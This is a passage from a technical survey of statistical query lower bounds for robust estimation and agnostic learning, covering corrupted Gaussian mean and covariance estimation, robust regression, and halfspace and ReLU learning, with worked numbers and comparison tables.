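Step 3 is easy to get wrong because the introduction to the 2017 paper gives the correlation itself as the required tolerance, while the formal statement, Proposition 3.3, has the square root. Using the correlation would raise the sample count from 5,000 to 100 million.

These figures are modest because 0.1 is ten times the typical inner product in 10,000 dimensions. At the typical value of 0.01, the correlation is 10⁻⁸, the tolerance is about 10⁻⁴, and a query requires on the order of 10⁸ samples, which is d². The proof cannot use the typical value directly, because a family in which every pair is that close to perpendicular would be too small. But c can be any small constant, and the family still becomes very large as d grows. A learner facing a distribution that matches three moments must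 then either use nearly d² samples for some query or make a number of queries that grows faster than any power of d. For general m, the number of samples for such a query is close to d^((m+1)/2)/χ². In the construction for the mean, χ² is at most of order δ, which further increases the number of samples each query requires.

The argument fails if χ² is infinite, for instance when A puts positive probability on a single value. Diakonikolas and Kane (2024), in *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions*, showed that this was a limitation of the proof by deriving nearly optimal SQ bounds from moment matching alone.

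The same construction gives lower bounds for other restricted classes of algorithm. Sum-of-squares algorithms solve a series of increasingly large convex optimisation problems, indexed by degree. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2024) proved that, with fewer than about d^((m+1)/2) samples, these algorithms cannot rule out a hidden direction, up to a degree that grows slowly with d. For m = 3 this is again d² samples. *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2025) gave the first such bound for tests that compare a polynomial of the data with a threshold.

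### The lower bound for the mean

To get from three matched moments to a super-polynomial bound, the number of moments has to grow as η shrinks. Diakonikolas and colleagues state the result for any c between 0 and 1/2 (a new constant, unrelated to the one that controls the inner products). Suppose that an SQ algorithm estimates the mean of every η-corrupted Gaussian with error at most of order

η·log(1/η)^(1/2 − c).

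The algorithm must then either make 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries or make some query with tolerance below d^(−Ω(log(1/η)^(c/2))). The theorem requires the dimension d to be at least some fixed power of log(1/η). It measures error in total variation distance, which for small shifts is proportional to the distance between the means.

The constant c sets how much of the factor √log(1/η) the algorithm tries to remove from the error. At c = 0 the error is the one the filter already achieves in polynomial time. At c = 1/2 the error would be of order η, and the exponent of d becomes log(1/η)^(1/4). Between these values, the exponent grows like the square root of the factor by which the error shrinks, so making the error four times smaller requires an exponent about twice as large. No fixed polynomial in d and 1/η bounds this complexity as η goes to 0. The filter's error is therefore the best that a polynomial-time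 SQ algorithm can achieve, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of log(1/η).

The exponent grows extremely slowly. The table sets all hidden constants to 1 and uses natural logarithms. The last column is for an algorithm that nearly matches the bound.

| η | Factor for the mean, √log(1/η) | Exponent of d in the lower bound, log(1/η)^(1/4) | Highest moment in the matching algorithm |
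|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.7 | 1.9 | 8 |
| 10⁻¹² | 5.3 | 2.3 | 12 |

The contamination rate would have to fall to 10⁻³² to double the exponent from its value at η = 0.01. For any fixed η, the exponent is a constant, and the theorem does not exclude an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in d. The dimension must also be large for the bound to be informative. In the detailed version of the theorem, the number of queries is 2^Ω(d^(1/12)). If the hidden constant is 1, this exceeds d only when d is above about 10²². Much of that comes from convenient choices in the proof, and a more careful count would give a far smaller threshold. Still, the theorem describes how the required computation grows and gives no usable figure for a data set with 5 per cent contamination and a thousand coordinates.

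### An algorithm that nearly matches the bound

The lower bound suggests how to get a smaller error than the filter by using more running time. The adversary can match only a limited number of the standard Gaussian's moments while keeping a large shift in the mean, so a learner who checks enough moments must find a mismatch. The 2017 paper proves that, in one dimension, if a Gaussian with an η fraction of corruption nearly agrees with a standard Gaussian on about √log(1/η) moments, then its true mean is within order η of 0.

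The proof uses a sine wave. If the true mean is a large multiple of η, one can choose the frequency so that the wave's average over clean data is many times η, while its average over a Gaussian centred at 0 is 0. Sine values lie between −1 and 1, so changing an η fraction of the data moves this average by at most about 2η, too little to cancel the difference. A Taylor polynomial of degree about √log(1/η) approximates the wave out to the distance beyond which clean points are too rare to matter. Further out, the polynomial is never below the wave, so corrupted points there only add to the discrepancy. Since the average of a polynomial depends only on moments, at least one moment up to that degree must differ from that of the Gaussian centred at 0.

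The full algorithm works as follows.

1. Run the ordinary filter, which gets within order η√log(1/η) of the mean, and move the origin to the estimate.
2. Estimate all the moments up to order k, the even number 2⌈√log(1/η)⌉, including mixed ones such as the average of x₁²x₅. In practice the algorithm uses Hermite polynomials in place of plain powers.
3. If the moments of some order are too far from the Gaussian ones, combine them into a single polynomial that is much larger on the received data than it should be. Discard the region where this polynomial is extreme, and go back to step 2.
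4. Otherwise, find the few directions in which the moments still disagree with a Gaussian. In all other directions the one-dimensional result guarantees that the mean is within order η of the origin.
5. In the small subspace that those few directions span, compute medians along a fine grid of directions and find a point consistent with all of them.

The error is of order η. The running time is d^O(√log(1/η)), plus a term for step 5 that depends only on η. The exponent is the square of the one in the lower bound. Both exponents grow without limit as η shrinks, but both are far below 1/η. The exponent that an SQ algorithm needs for an error of order η lies somewhere between them. At η = 0.01 the algorithm needs all moments up to order 6, and with 100 coordinates the sixth-order table alone has 10¹² entries (many of them repeats). Few users would accept that much computation to reduce the error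 by a factor of about two.

### The same argument for the covariance

A similar bound holds when the mean is 0 and the learner has to estimate the covariance matrix. The error is now the largest difference between the estimated and true variance along any direction. The 2016 filter achieves error η log(1/η) in polynomial time, while an estimator with unlimited computation can achieve error of order η. The extra factor, log(1/η), is about 4.6 at η = 0.01.

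In the hard case, the clean data have variance (1 − δ)² along the secret direction and 1 in every other. The adversary hides the missing variance by moving an η fraction of the points outwards to a distance of √log(1/η). Each adds about log(1/η) to the sum of squares, so together they can hide a deficit of order η log(1/η). As before, a polynomial on an interval corrects the other moments, and the distance between the clean and the corrupted distribution is now of order δm⁴/log(1/δ). Diakonikolas and colleagues conclude that achieving an error of order η log(1/η)^(1 − c), for c between 0 and 1, requires either 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries or a tolerance below d^(−Ω(log(1/η)^(c/4))). For an error of order η, the exponent of d is again log(1/η)^(1/4). The bound holds even if the learner knows that every variance lies between 1/2 and 2.

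### Why the bound needs an adversary who can delete

The construction fails under Huber contamination, where the adversary can only add points. In the one-dimensional example, the adversary lowered the density between 0 and 2. A Huber adversary cannot do this, because the received density must be at least 1 − η times the clean density everywhere.

To calculate how much the adversary loses, suppose that the clean data have mean δ and variance 1, and that the adversary adds an η fraction of points to make the overall mean 0.

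- The added points must average −(1 − η)δ/η, so the average of their squares is at least the square of that number.
- The average of x² over all the data is then at least (1 − η) + (1 − η)δ²/η.
- For the data to match a standard Gaussian in its second moment too, this must not exceed 1. That forces δ to be at most η/√(1 − η).

Two moments are thus enough to limit the hidden shift to about η, the unavoidable error. At η = 0.0375 the adversary can hide a shift of 0.038, compared with 0.1 in the earlier example. An adversary who can delete points also removes some on the right, which cancels the extra spread from the planted points. Diakonikolas and colleagues describe the two kinds of corruption as colluding. For the covariance, a similar calculation with the fourth moment limits the hidden δ to about 2.2η when η is small.

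When the adversary only adds points, *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* gives a polynomial-time algorithm that reaches an error of order η. The failure of one lower-bound construction would not by itself show that this problem is easier, but the algorithm and the lower bound together separate the two kinds of contamination computationally. Both allow an error of order η with unlimited time, but a polynomial-time algorithm can reach it only for added points, at least if algorithms for the other kind are restricted to SQ algorithms. The separation is less sharp for the covariance. The known algorithm for added points takes time polynomial in d but quasi-polynomial in 1/η, meaning that the exponent of 1/η grows like a power of log(1/η), while the exponent of d does not grow as η shrinks.

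The comparison also shows that, for the Gaussian mean, the computational hardness comes from the adversary's ability to delete clean data, not from its knowledge of the sample. The adversary in *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* inspects all the clean points before choosing what to add, and the efficient algorithm still succeeds. The adversary in the lower bound must choose its distribution before seeing any sample, but it can delete.

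Later work extended the advantage of the Huber model to related problems. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (2023) noted that every earlier polynomial-time method for linear regression with Gaussian inputs had error larger than optimal by a factor of √log(1/η), even when the adversary could only add points. *Robust Sparse Estimation for Gaussians with Optimal Error under Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) removed such extra factors for sparse versions of mean estimation, principal component analysis and regression, where only a few coordinates matter. In these problems, the extra error was due to the earlier algorithms, as it had been for mean estimation before 2017.

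## Lower bounds on the number of samples an efficient algorithm needs

When fast algorithms estimate a Gaussian mean, their error appears to stay slightly above the best possible, and no polynomial amount of extra data seems to help. In other problems, a fast algorithm can match the error of exhaustive search but needs many more samples, often about the square of the number exhaustive search needs. Statistical query (SQ) lower bounds suggest that much of this increase is unavoidable. In these bounds, an SQ algorithm's sample count is the number of samples needed to simulate its most precise query.

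### Estimating a sparse mean

Suppose the data come from a d-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction and a mean with at most k nonzero coordinates, where k is well below √d. On clean data, a learner can average each coordinate and set the small averages to 0. For a fixed accuracy, this takes about k log d samples, and no algorithm can do better. If a small fraction of the data is corrupted, k log d samples are still enough for an algorithm with exponential running time, but the fast algorithms known in 2017 used about k² log d.

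For k = 100 and d = 1,000,000, ignoring constants, an algorithm with unlimited computation needs 1,400 samples and a fast algorithm needs 140,000. Without corruption, the fast algorithm also needs only 1,400, so the whole gap comes from the corruption.

An example shows where the square comes from. Let the true mean be 0.05 in each of 100 coordinates and 0 in the rest, so its length is 0.5. The adversary adds points drawn from a Gaussian with mean −0.45 in each of those 100 coordinates, until they make up 10 per cent of the data. Every coordinate of the received data now averages 0.

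The planted points raise the variance along the direction of the true mean from 1 to 3.25, but this increase is spread over 100 coordinates, so the covariance between any two of them is only 0.0225. A learner who examines pairs of coordinates has to find these among 500 billion pairs, where the largest covariance that arises by chance in N samples is about 7.3/√N. The planted pairs therefore stand out only after about 106,000 samples. On clean data, the learner has to find the coordinates with mean 0.05 among a million, which takes about 11,000 samples. If k doubles and the length of the mean stays the same, the number of samples needed doubles on clean data and quadruples on contaminated data. Exhaustive search can detect the full increase in variance because it tests each set of 100 coordinates as a whole, but there are about 10^442 such sets.

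In 2017 Diakonikolas and colleagues used this construction, with a hidden direction that involves only k coordinates, to prove a lower bound for all SQ algorithms. The bound applies when the true mean has length 1, the algorithm must come within 1/2 of it, and d is at least 8k². For any constant c between 0 and 1, an SQ algorithm that uses fewer than about k^(2−3c) samples must make at least d^Ω(ck^c) queries. As c shrinks, the sample threshold approaches k², but the lower bound on queries grows more slowly with k.

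At k = 100 and d = 1,000,000, the theorem gives no useful lower bound on the number of samples. With c = 0.1 and constants ignored, it implies only that an algorithm using fewer than 2,500 samples must make at least nine queries. With c = 0.2 the threshold falls to 630 samples, which is below the 1,400 that every algorithm needs. The theorem also sets the contamination rate at k^(−c/4), which is 0.89 when c = 0.1, so the adversary would control most of the data. Even with c = 0.3, the rate falls to 10 per cent only when k is about 10^13. The figure of 140,000 samples is therefore what known algorithms need at this size, while the theorem shows only how the requirement grows. A reduction from planted clique, the problem of finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network, gives separate evidence for the quadratic gap.

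### Estimating a covariance to within a factor of two

In the second problem the mean is 0, and the learner must estimate the variance in every direction to within a factor of 2. On clean data, the sample covariance achieves this with a number of samples proportional to d. When a small fraction of the data is corrupted, an exponential-time algorithm still needs only that many, but the known fast algorithms use about d². For d = 1,000, that is roughly a thousand samples compared with a million.

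These fast algorithms also control the combined error over all directions, which the problem does not require and which takes about d² samples even on clean data. An algorithm that solves only the stated problem might therefore need far fewer samples.

The lower bound makes this unlikely, at least for SQ algorithms. Take η = 0.05, and let the clean data have variance 0.158 along a secret direction and 1 in every other. The adversary places half of its points around +4 along the secret direction and half around −4. The received data then have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0 in that direction, as a standard Gaussian does. A learner that uses the sample covariance overestimates the clean variance there by a factor of about six. The lowest-order moment that differs from the Gaussian's is the fourth, which is 17.8 instead of 3.

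With three matched moments, the hidden-direction method gives a bound of about d²/χ² samples, where χ² again measures how far the received data are from Gaussian along the secret direction. Formally, for any c between 0 and 1/6, an SQ algorithm with fewer than about d^(2−5c) samples needs at least 2^Ω(d^(c/3)) queries.

The theorem's condition that the contamination rate η is at most c/ln d needs correcting. The proof requires χ² to be at most about d^c, and χ² grows roughly like e^(0.8/η), so η must be at least of order 1/(c·ln d). For any fixed small η, the bound still grows almost as fast as d², but d²/χ² exceeds d only when d is above χ², which is about 11,000 at η = 0.05.

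Both bounds hold under Huber contamination, since the adversary only adds points in both constructions. When the task is to estimate the mean of an ordinary Gaussian, adding points without removing any raises the variance, which reveals the contamination. The variance also rises in the sparse problem, but an efficient algorithm needs many samples to find the directions in which it rises. In the covariance problem, the algorithm does not know the true variance, so the adversary can start with a distribution whose variance is too low and use the added points to make up the difference.

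### Low-degree tests

A low-degree test decides between two hypotheses about the data by computing a low-degree polynomial of the samples and comparing its value with a threshold. The polynomial's variables are all the coordinates of all N samples, so it can multiply coordinates from different samples. A statistical query instead averages a function of one sample at a time.

For example, an algorithm can test whether a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction has mean 0 or a mean of length 0.1 in an unknown direction by adding up the inner products of all pairs of samples. This sum is a polynomial of degree 2 in the samples. Each pair contributes 0 on average if the mean is 0, and 0.01 on average otherwise.

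The advantage of a polynomial is the difference between its average values under the two explanations, divided by its standard deviation under the first. In the example with d = 10,000, the advantage is about N/14,000, so it reaches 1 at about 14,000 samples. Theorists treat an advantage below 1 as a failure, but an advantage above 1 does not guarantee success because the definition does not account for how much the polynomial varies under the second explanation.

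A polynomial of degree ℓ corresponds roughly to an algorithm that takes (Nd)^ℓ steps, and by convention the algorithm counts as fast if ℓ is at most a fixed power of log N. A low-degree lower bound shows that every polynomial below a certain degree has a small advantage unless N is large. Many SQ lower bounds imply similar low-degree bounds.

In the same testing problem, corruption can also increase the number of samples needed for reasons unrelated to computation. On clean data, the number of samples the test needs grows like √d. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that if a Huber adversary controls a fraction of the data equal to one hundredth of the shift in the mean, every algorithm, however slow, needs a number of samples proportional to d.

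### Regression when the corruption ignores the inputs

In linear regression, each input x comes with a numerical response y close to x·β, where β is an unknown vector. In *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025), Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues studied a version with Gaussian inputs in which clean responses equal x·β exactly. An oblivious adversary adds errors to the other responses, but must choose the distribution of those errors without looking at the inputs. This adversary is weak enough that the learner can recover β even when most responses are wrong, so it is convenient to work with the clean fraction α = 1 − η.

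A learner with unlimited time needs about d/α samples. That many samples contain about d clean ones, and once slightly more than d points fit a single β exactly, that β must be the true one. The learner can find these points by trying every subset. Known polynomial-time algorithms need about d/α² samples. They also work when the clean responses have Gaussian noise, a harder version that no algorithm can solve with fewer than d/α² samples. It was unknown whether a polynomial-time algorithm could use exact responses to succeed with fewer samples.

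The SQ lower bound indicates that an efficient algorithm cannot fully match the sample count of an algorithm with unlimited computation. Up to logarithmic factors, an SQ algorithm needs either √d/α² samples or a number of queries that grows faster than any power of d. For d = 1,000 and α = 0.01, an algorithm with unlimited computation needs about 100,000 samples, the lower bound is about 316,000, and the known fast algorithms use 10 million. With α = 0.1, the lower bound is only about 3,200, which is less than the 10,000 needed with unlimited computation. The bound therefore shows a gap between efficient and unlimited computation only when α is below about 1/√d, or 3 per cent in this example.

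The proof starts with Gaussian noise in every response. No algorithm could then distinguish a short vector β from 0 with fewer than about √d/‖β‖² samples, where ‖β‖ is the length of β. But continuous noise is almost never exactly 0, so no response would be clean. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore round the noise to a grid of evenly spaced values with Gaussian weights. A spacing of 0.025 makes about 1 per cent of the errors exactly 0. The rounding barely changes the low moments, and an SQ algorithm cannot detect the grid as long as β is longer than the spacing by logarithmic factors. Choosing ‖β‖ just above α gives the bound.

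Lattice basis reduction, which gets around some SQ lower bounds, can exploit exact grids of this kind. The evidence of hardness is therefore weaker here than for the two Gaussian problems, whose hard cases have no grid. Diakonikolas and colleagues expect low-degree tests to fail on their hard cases too, but have not proved it.

### Regression when the corruption depends on the inputs

*Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has a stronger adversary. Inputs are again clean and Gaussian, and clean responses carry Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. With probability η, the adversary replaces a response with any value, which may depend on the input.

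If the adversary could also corrupt the inputs, as in Huber contamination, no amount of data would bring the error in β below a constant times ση. With clean inputs, the best possible error is of order

σ·(√(d/N) + η/√log(Nη²/d + e)).

This goes to 0 as the number of samples per dimension grows, even if η stays fixed. Statisticians call such estimation consistent. A 2020 paper claimed that clean inputs don't bring this improvement, but Diakonikolas and colleagues found that the adversary in its proof also changed the distribution of the inputs.

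The improvement comes from large inputs. In one dimension, β is a slope, and a wrong response at a large x tilts the fitted line less than the same error at a small x. The learner can therefore discard every example with |x| below some threshold and fit the rest by median regression, which minimises the sum of the absolute errors |y − xβ|. In high dimensions, selecting inputs by length fails because nearly all of them have length close to √d. An input can still be large along a particular direction, so the optimal estimator selects examples separately for every direction, which takes exhaustive search. Even then, the error falls slowly as the number of samples grows. With η = 0.1 and a million samples per dimension, it is only about three times smaller than ση, ignoring constants.

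Ordinary median regression on all the data is a linear program and runs in polynomial time, but its error stops falling at order ση. To reduce the error to ση/r for some r above 1, a learner with unlimited computation needs about (d/η²)·e^(r²) samples. An SQ algorithm needs either d^Ω(r²) samples or a number of queries exponential in a power of d. For d = 1,000, η = 0.1 and r = 2, the first formula gives 5.5 million samples and the second gives 10^12, if the hidden constant in the exponent is 1. Low-degree tests also need d^Ω(r²) samples to reach an advantage of at least 1, for degrees up to a power of d.

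For the lower bound, the adversary must deceive a learner who examines the inputs separately for each value of the response y. The adversary chooses the false responses so that, for any given y, the inputs match about r² moments of a Gaussian along the direction of β. The adversary cannot change the inputs, so their distribution over all values of y together must remain exactly Gaussian.

Consistent estimation depends on the adversary corrupting responses at the same rate η for every input. If the adversary can concentrate its corruptions on large inputs, with only the average rate fixed at η, the best possible error returns to order ση. Huber regression, a polynomial-time method that gives large errors less weight than least squares does, achieves this error up to a logarithmic factor in the dimension.

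### Where the bounds do not meet

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, except for the log d in the sparse problem.

| Problem | Samples with unlimited computation | Samples for known fast algorithms | SQ lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mean | k log d | k² log d | k^(2−3c) |
| Covariance within a factor of 2 | d | d² | d^(2−5c) |
| Noiseless regression, oblivious errors | d/α | d/α² | √d/α² |
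| Regression, adaptive responses, error ση/r | (d/η²)·e^(r²) | median regression stops at order ση | d^Ω(r²) |

Without corruption, a fast algorithm can solve all four problems with the optimal order of samples. The adversary creates the gap between the optimal sample size and what a fast algorithm needs by making the data look Gaussian, or nearly so, along the relevant direction.

In the first three problems, a developer can avoid the hardness by collecting enough additional data. Squaring the sample size is enough for the first two, and multiplying it by 1/α is enough for the third. In the fourth, the sample size an SQ algorithm needs is a power of d that grows with r², so no fixed power is enough for every r. The fourth problem is more like estimating a Gaussian mean than like the other three, because a fast algorithm with a realistic amount of data ends up with a larger error.

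For sparse means and covariances, the upper and lower bounds nearly agree for very large k and d. For the oblivious problem, they differ by a factor of √d. Diakonikolas and colleagues conjecture that the true requirement is d/α² samples, but proving this would require different hard cases, because an efficient algorithm can solve the current ones with about √d/α² samples. For the adaptive problem, they do not give an algorithm that reaches the smaller error with d^O(r²) samples, so the lower bound has no matching upper bound.

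## Statistical-query lower bounds when only the labels are corrupted

Filtering the inputs does not help when an adversary can change only the labels, because the inputs keep their clean distribution. In this agnostic setting, polynomial regression learns halfspaces over Gaussian inputs to error OPT + ε in time d^O(1/ε²), while a learner with unlimited computation needs only about d/ε² samples. Papers from 2020 and 2021 show that statistical query (SQ) algorithms cannot do much better than polynomial regression.

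### The two learning problems

A halfspace labels an input x with the sign of w·x − t, where the vector w and the number t are unknown. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), the most common building block of neural networks, returns w·x − t when that is positive and 0 otherwise. For halfspaces, the loss is the error rate, also called the 0-1 loss. For ReLUs, the labels y are real numbers, and the loss of a hypothesis h is usually the squared loss, the average of (h(x) − y)². In both problems, the inputs are standard Gaussian, the labels are arbitrary, and the learner must return a hypothesis with loss at most OPT + ε.

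Before 2020, the evidence of hardness left a lot of room for faster algorithms. A 2014 reduction by Adam Klivans and Pravesh Kothari from a noisy parity problem implied a running time of at least d^Ω(log(1/ε)) for halfspaces. Diakonikolas, Kane and Zarifis (2020) point out in *Near-Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLUs* that the reduction's hard cases could not give a stronger bound, because an algorithm solves them in about that time. At ε = 0.01, log(1/ε) is 4.6, whereas 1/ε² is 10,000.

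### Labels that no low-degree polynomial can predict

Let z be a single standard Gaussian input whose true label is the sign of z. The adversary flips the labels of the 23.9 per cent of inputs that are further than 1.177 from 0. The labels are now +1 between 0 and 1.177 and below −1.177, and −1 everywhere else.

By symmetry, these labels average 0, and so does their product with z². Their product with z also averages 0, because 1.177 is √(2 ln 2), the distance at which the contributions of the flipped and unflipped inputs cancel. Every polynomial of degree at most 2 therefore has correlation 0 with the labels, where correlation means the average of the product. Yet the sign of z matches the label for 76.1 per cent of inputs, a correlation of 0.52.

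The line z/1.177 differs from the threshold function, the sign of z, by 0.52 on average, and no polynomial of degree 2 or less comes closer. The proof compares f − p with g, where f is the sign of z, p is any such polynomial and g is the corrupted labels. Since p has correlation 0 with g, f − p has the same correlation with g as f does, which is 0.52. Since |g| is at most 1, the average of |f − p| is at least 0.52.

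So a label pattern of this kind limits how well polynomials can approximate f. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021) show the converse in *The Optimality of Polynomial Regression for Agnostic Learning under Gaussian Marginals*. If every polynomial of degree below ℓ differs from f by at least 2ε on average, then there is a function g, with values between −1 and 1, that has correlation 0 with all of those polynomials and at least 2ε with f.

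The proof treats the search for g as a linear program with one condition for each polynomial. By linear programming duality, it has a solution unless some combination of its conditions is a contradiction. Here a contradiction would give a polynomial of degree below ℓ that is closer than 2ε to f, which the assumption rules out. Because there are infinitely many conditions, the full proof needs a theorem from functional analysis. Where g(z) lies strictly between −1 and 1, the adversary sets the label to +1 with probability (1 + g(z))/2 and to −1 otherwise.

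For the threshold, explicit label patterns also exist at higher degrees. Labels that change sign at 0, ±0.933 and ±1.959 are uncorrelated with every polynomial up to degree 4, and their correlation with the sign of z is 0.40. With ℓ sign changes, the correlation is about 0.89/√ℓ. The adversary must therefore accept half the correlation to make the labels uncorrelated with polynomials of up to four times the degree, which gives the 1/ε².

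### Hiding the pattern in a secret direction

In d dimensions, the adversary picks a secret unit vector v and labels each input x according to g(v·x). For either label, the inputs with that label have a standard Gaussian distribution in every direction orthogonal to v, and their first ℓ − 1 moments along v match a Gaussian's. Both are hidden-direction distributions, so the argument for the corrupted Gaussian mean applies. The patterns for two directions v and w have correlation at most |v·w|^ℓ, and the oracle can answer nearly every query as if the labels were fair coin tosses.

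A successful agnostic learner would reveal the difference:

1. Under the pattern, the halfspace that uses the sign of v·x has correlation at least 2ε with the labels, so OPT is at most 1/2 − ε.
2. A learner with excess error ε/2 returns a hypothesis with error at most 1/2 − ε/2.
3. If the labels are fair coin tosses, every hypothesis has error exactly 1/2.
4. One more query, for the correlation between the hypothesis and the labels, tells the two cases apart.

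The learner must therefore have used as many queries, or as precise a query, as finding a hidden direction requires.

The general theorem applies to any class that contains the copies, in all orientations, of a ±1-valued function f of a few variables. Let ℓ be the smallest degree at which some polynomial differs from f by less than 2ε on average. An SQ algorithm that learns the class to error OPT + ε must either make a query with tolerance at most d^−Ω(ℓ) or use at least 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries. The theorem requires that ε be at least d^−c for a small constant c, and that f have at most d^a variables for some constant a < 1/2.

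Polynomial regression needs a degree ℓ at which the average difference is about 2ε, and an SQ algorithm can carry it out with complexity d^O(ℓ). The same degree therefore determines both the upper and the lower bound. For halfspaces, approximation theory shows that this degree is of order 1/ε², so the lower bound is d^Ω(1/ε²). *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren, 2023) later proved a nearly matching bound for all algorithms, assuming that Learning with Errors is hard.

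### The exponent at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.01

The value of 1/ε² is 100 at ε = 0.1 and 10,000 at ε = 0.01. The figure of 0.89/√ℓ gives a constant of about 0.2, which reduces the degrees to about 20 and 2,000. The table shows the consequences for 100 coordinates, ignoring constants in the sample sizes.

| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Samples with unlimited computation, d/ε² | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
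| Degree of the polynomial | 20 | 2,000 |
| Coefficients in polynomial regression | 3 × 10²² | 10¹⁷³ |

For large d, the hidden-direction argument gives a sample count for the most precise query close to d^(ℓ/2), which is d¹⁰ at ε = 0.1 and d¹⁰⁰⁰ at ε = 0.01. The d¹⁰⁰⁰ figure cannot hold at d = 100, because 100¹⁰⁰⁰ far exceeds the 10¹⁷³ coefficients of polynomial regression. Requiring ε ≥ d^−c excludes such cases, so d must grow quickly as ε shrinks. The difference hardly matters in practice, because even the 10²² coefficients for d = 100 and ε = 0.1 are too many to fit.

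### Other classes of function

Diakonikolas and colleagues also applied their theorem to richer classes, where the bounds were less tight. For classifiers given by the sign of a degree-q polynomial, they proved that regression needs degree at least of order q²/ε², while the best upper bound at the time was q²/ε⁴. For intersections of k halfspaces, the lower bound was √(log k)/ε and the upper bound was log(k)/ε⁴, ignoring smaller factors.

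The upper bounds in Klivans and colleagues are lower, even though they hold when inputs are corrupted too. For Gaussian inputs, the exponents are q²/ε² for polynomial classifiers and log(k)/ε² for intersections, up to logarithmic factors. The exponent for polynomial classifiers has the same form as the SQ lower bound for corrupted labels.

Dachman-Soled and co-authors proved an analogous theorem for the hypercube in 2015. They hid the pattern in a random subset of the coordinates, whereas the Gaussian version uses a random subspace. Polynomial regression remains the standard method in both settings. According to *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area* (2026), it is effectively the only choice for efficient agnostic learning when the learner knows something about the input distribution.

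### Two earlier proofs with exponent 1/ε

In June 2020 two groups independently proved SQ lower bounds for learning halfspaces to excess error ε, with an exponent of order 1/ε. Diakonikolas and colleagues showed that an SQ algorithm needs at least d^(c/ε) queries of tolerance d^(−c/ε), for some constant c and ε at least d^−c. Their proof also hides a label pattern in a secret direction. They proved that for every ℓ, some pattern with at most ℓ sign changes is uncorrelated with all polynomials of degree below ℓ.

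To show that some halfspace fits such a pattern, they used an averaging argument. A pattern with ℓ sign changes is a sum of ℓ thresholds with alternating signs, plus a constant. Its correlation with itself is 1, so at least one of the thresholds has correlation 1/ℓ or more with it. This estimate is pessimistic, since the patterns with three and five sign changes have correlations of 0.52 and 0.40 with the sign of z, while averaging guarantees only 0.33 and 0.20. Replacing 1/ℓ with 0.89/√ℓ raises the exponent from 1/ε to 1/ε².

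Goel, Gollakota and Klivans (2020), in *Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients*, did not construct a new label pattern. They showed that an agnostic learner for a single unit, such as a halfspace or a ReLU, would also give a learner for small neural networks, which other researchers had already proved hard for SQ algorithms. In these networks, the average label at x is ψ(f\*(x)), where f\* is an average of k units and ψ is a known increasing function. The reduction starts with an arbitrary guess f and repeats three steps:

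1. Replace each label y by the residual y − ψ(f(x)), the part that the current guess does not explain.
2. Use the agnostic learner to find a function h that correlates with the residual almost as well as the best single unit does.
3. Replace f by a weighted average of f and h, with less weight on h in each round.

If the guess f is poor, f\* − f correlates with the residual. Since f\* is an average of units, at least one unit must correlate with the residual better than f does. No single unit generates the residuals, so they act as corrupted labels, and the reduction therefore needs an agnostic learner. Formally, the procedure is gradient descent on a specially chosen convex loss, and the excess loss after T rounds falls in proportion to 1/T. Every step needs only statistical queries.

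In the hard networks, the k units point in evenly spaced directions within a secret plane and have alternating signs. Learning them takes 2^(d^c) queries, for a constant c below 1/2, unless some query has tolerance below d^−Θ(k). For halfspaces k can be of order 1/ε. The resulting theorem is that an agnostic SQ learner must make at least 2^(d^c)·ε queries or use a tolerance below d^−Θ(1/ε). (The formal version has ε³ in place of ε.)

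For fixed ε, this number of queries is exponential in a power of d, while the bound of Diakonikolas and colleagues is only a fixed power of d. The reduction also works for every unit whose response is not a polynomial. However, an agnostic learner for single units does not in general give an agnostic learner for their combinations. For example, rules that look at a single yes-or-no attribute are easy to learn agnostically, but majority votes over them are halfspaces, which are hard to learn agnostically.

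### ReLU regression

Low-degree polynomials fit a ReLU more easily than a halfspace, because a ReLU has a kink where a halfspace has a jump. A polynomial needs degree of order 1/ε to approximate a ReLU to within an average absolute difference of ε, and degree of order 1/ε^(4/3) for a root-mean-square difference of ε. Diakonikolas and colleagues derived a lower bound from each of these degree requirements, with the excess error ε measured on the square root of the squared loss.

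The lower bound with the larger exponent, 1/ε^(4/3), applies only to correlational SQ algorithms, which can query the average of the label times a function of the input but nothing else about the labels. Gradient descent on the squared loss is one example. Polynomial regression with squared loss matches this bound. For general SQ algorithms, the lower bound has exponent 1/ε, so a faster algorithm that uses other queries may exist.

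The next table compares the exponents of d, with constants set to 1. The exponent for the sigmoid, a smooth version of the threshold, is the one for correlational algorithms.

| Unit | Exponent | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspace | 1/ε² | 100 | 10,000 |
| ReLU, correlational SQ | 1/ε^(4/3) | 22 | 464 |
| ReLU, general SQ lower bound | 1/ε | 10 | 100 |
| Sigmoid, correlational SQ | log²(1/ε) | 5.3 | 21 |

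When labels are real numbers, a general SQ algorithm can examine the inputs with each label value separately, so each group has to look Gaussian. The proof achieves this by using only two label values, +C and −C, where C can be as large as 1/ε. If the labels were ±1, the best ReLU would reduce the squared loss only by about the square of its correlation with the labels, and the same patterns would give an exponent of order 1/√ε, or 10 instead of 100 at ε = 0.01.

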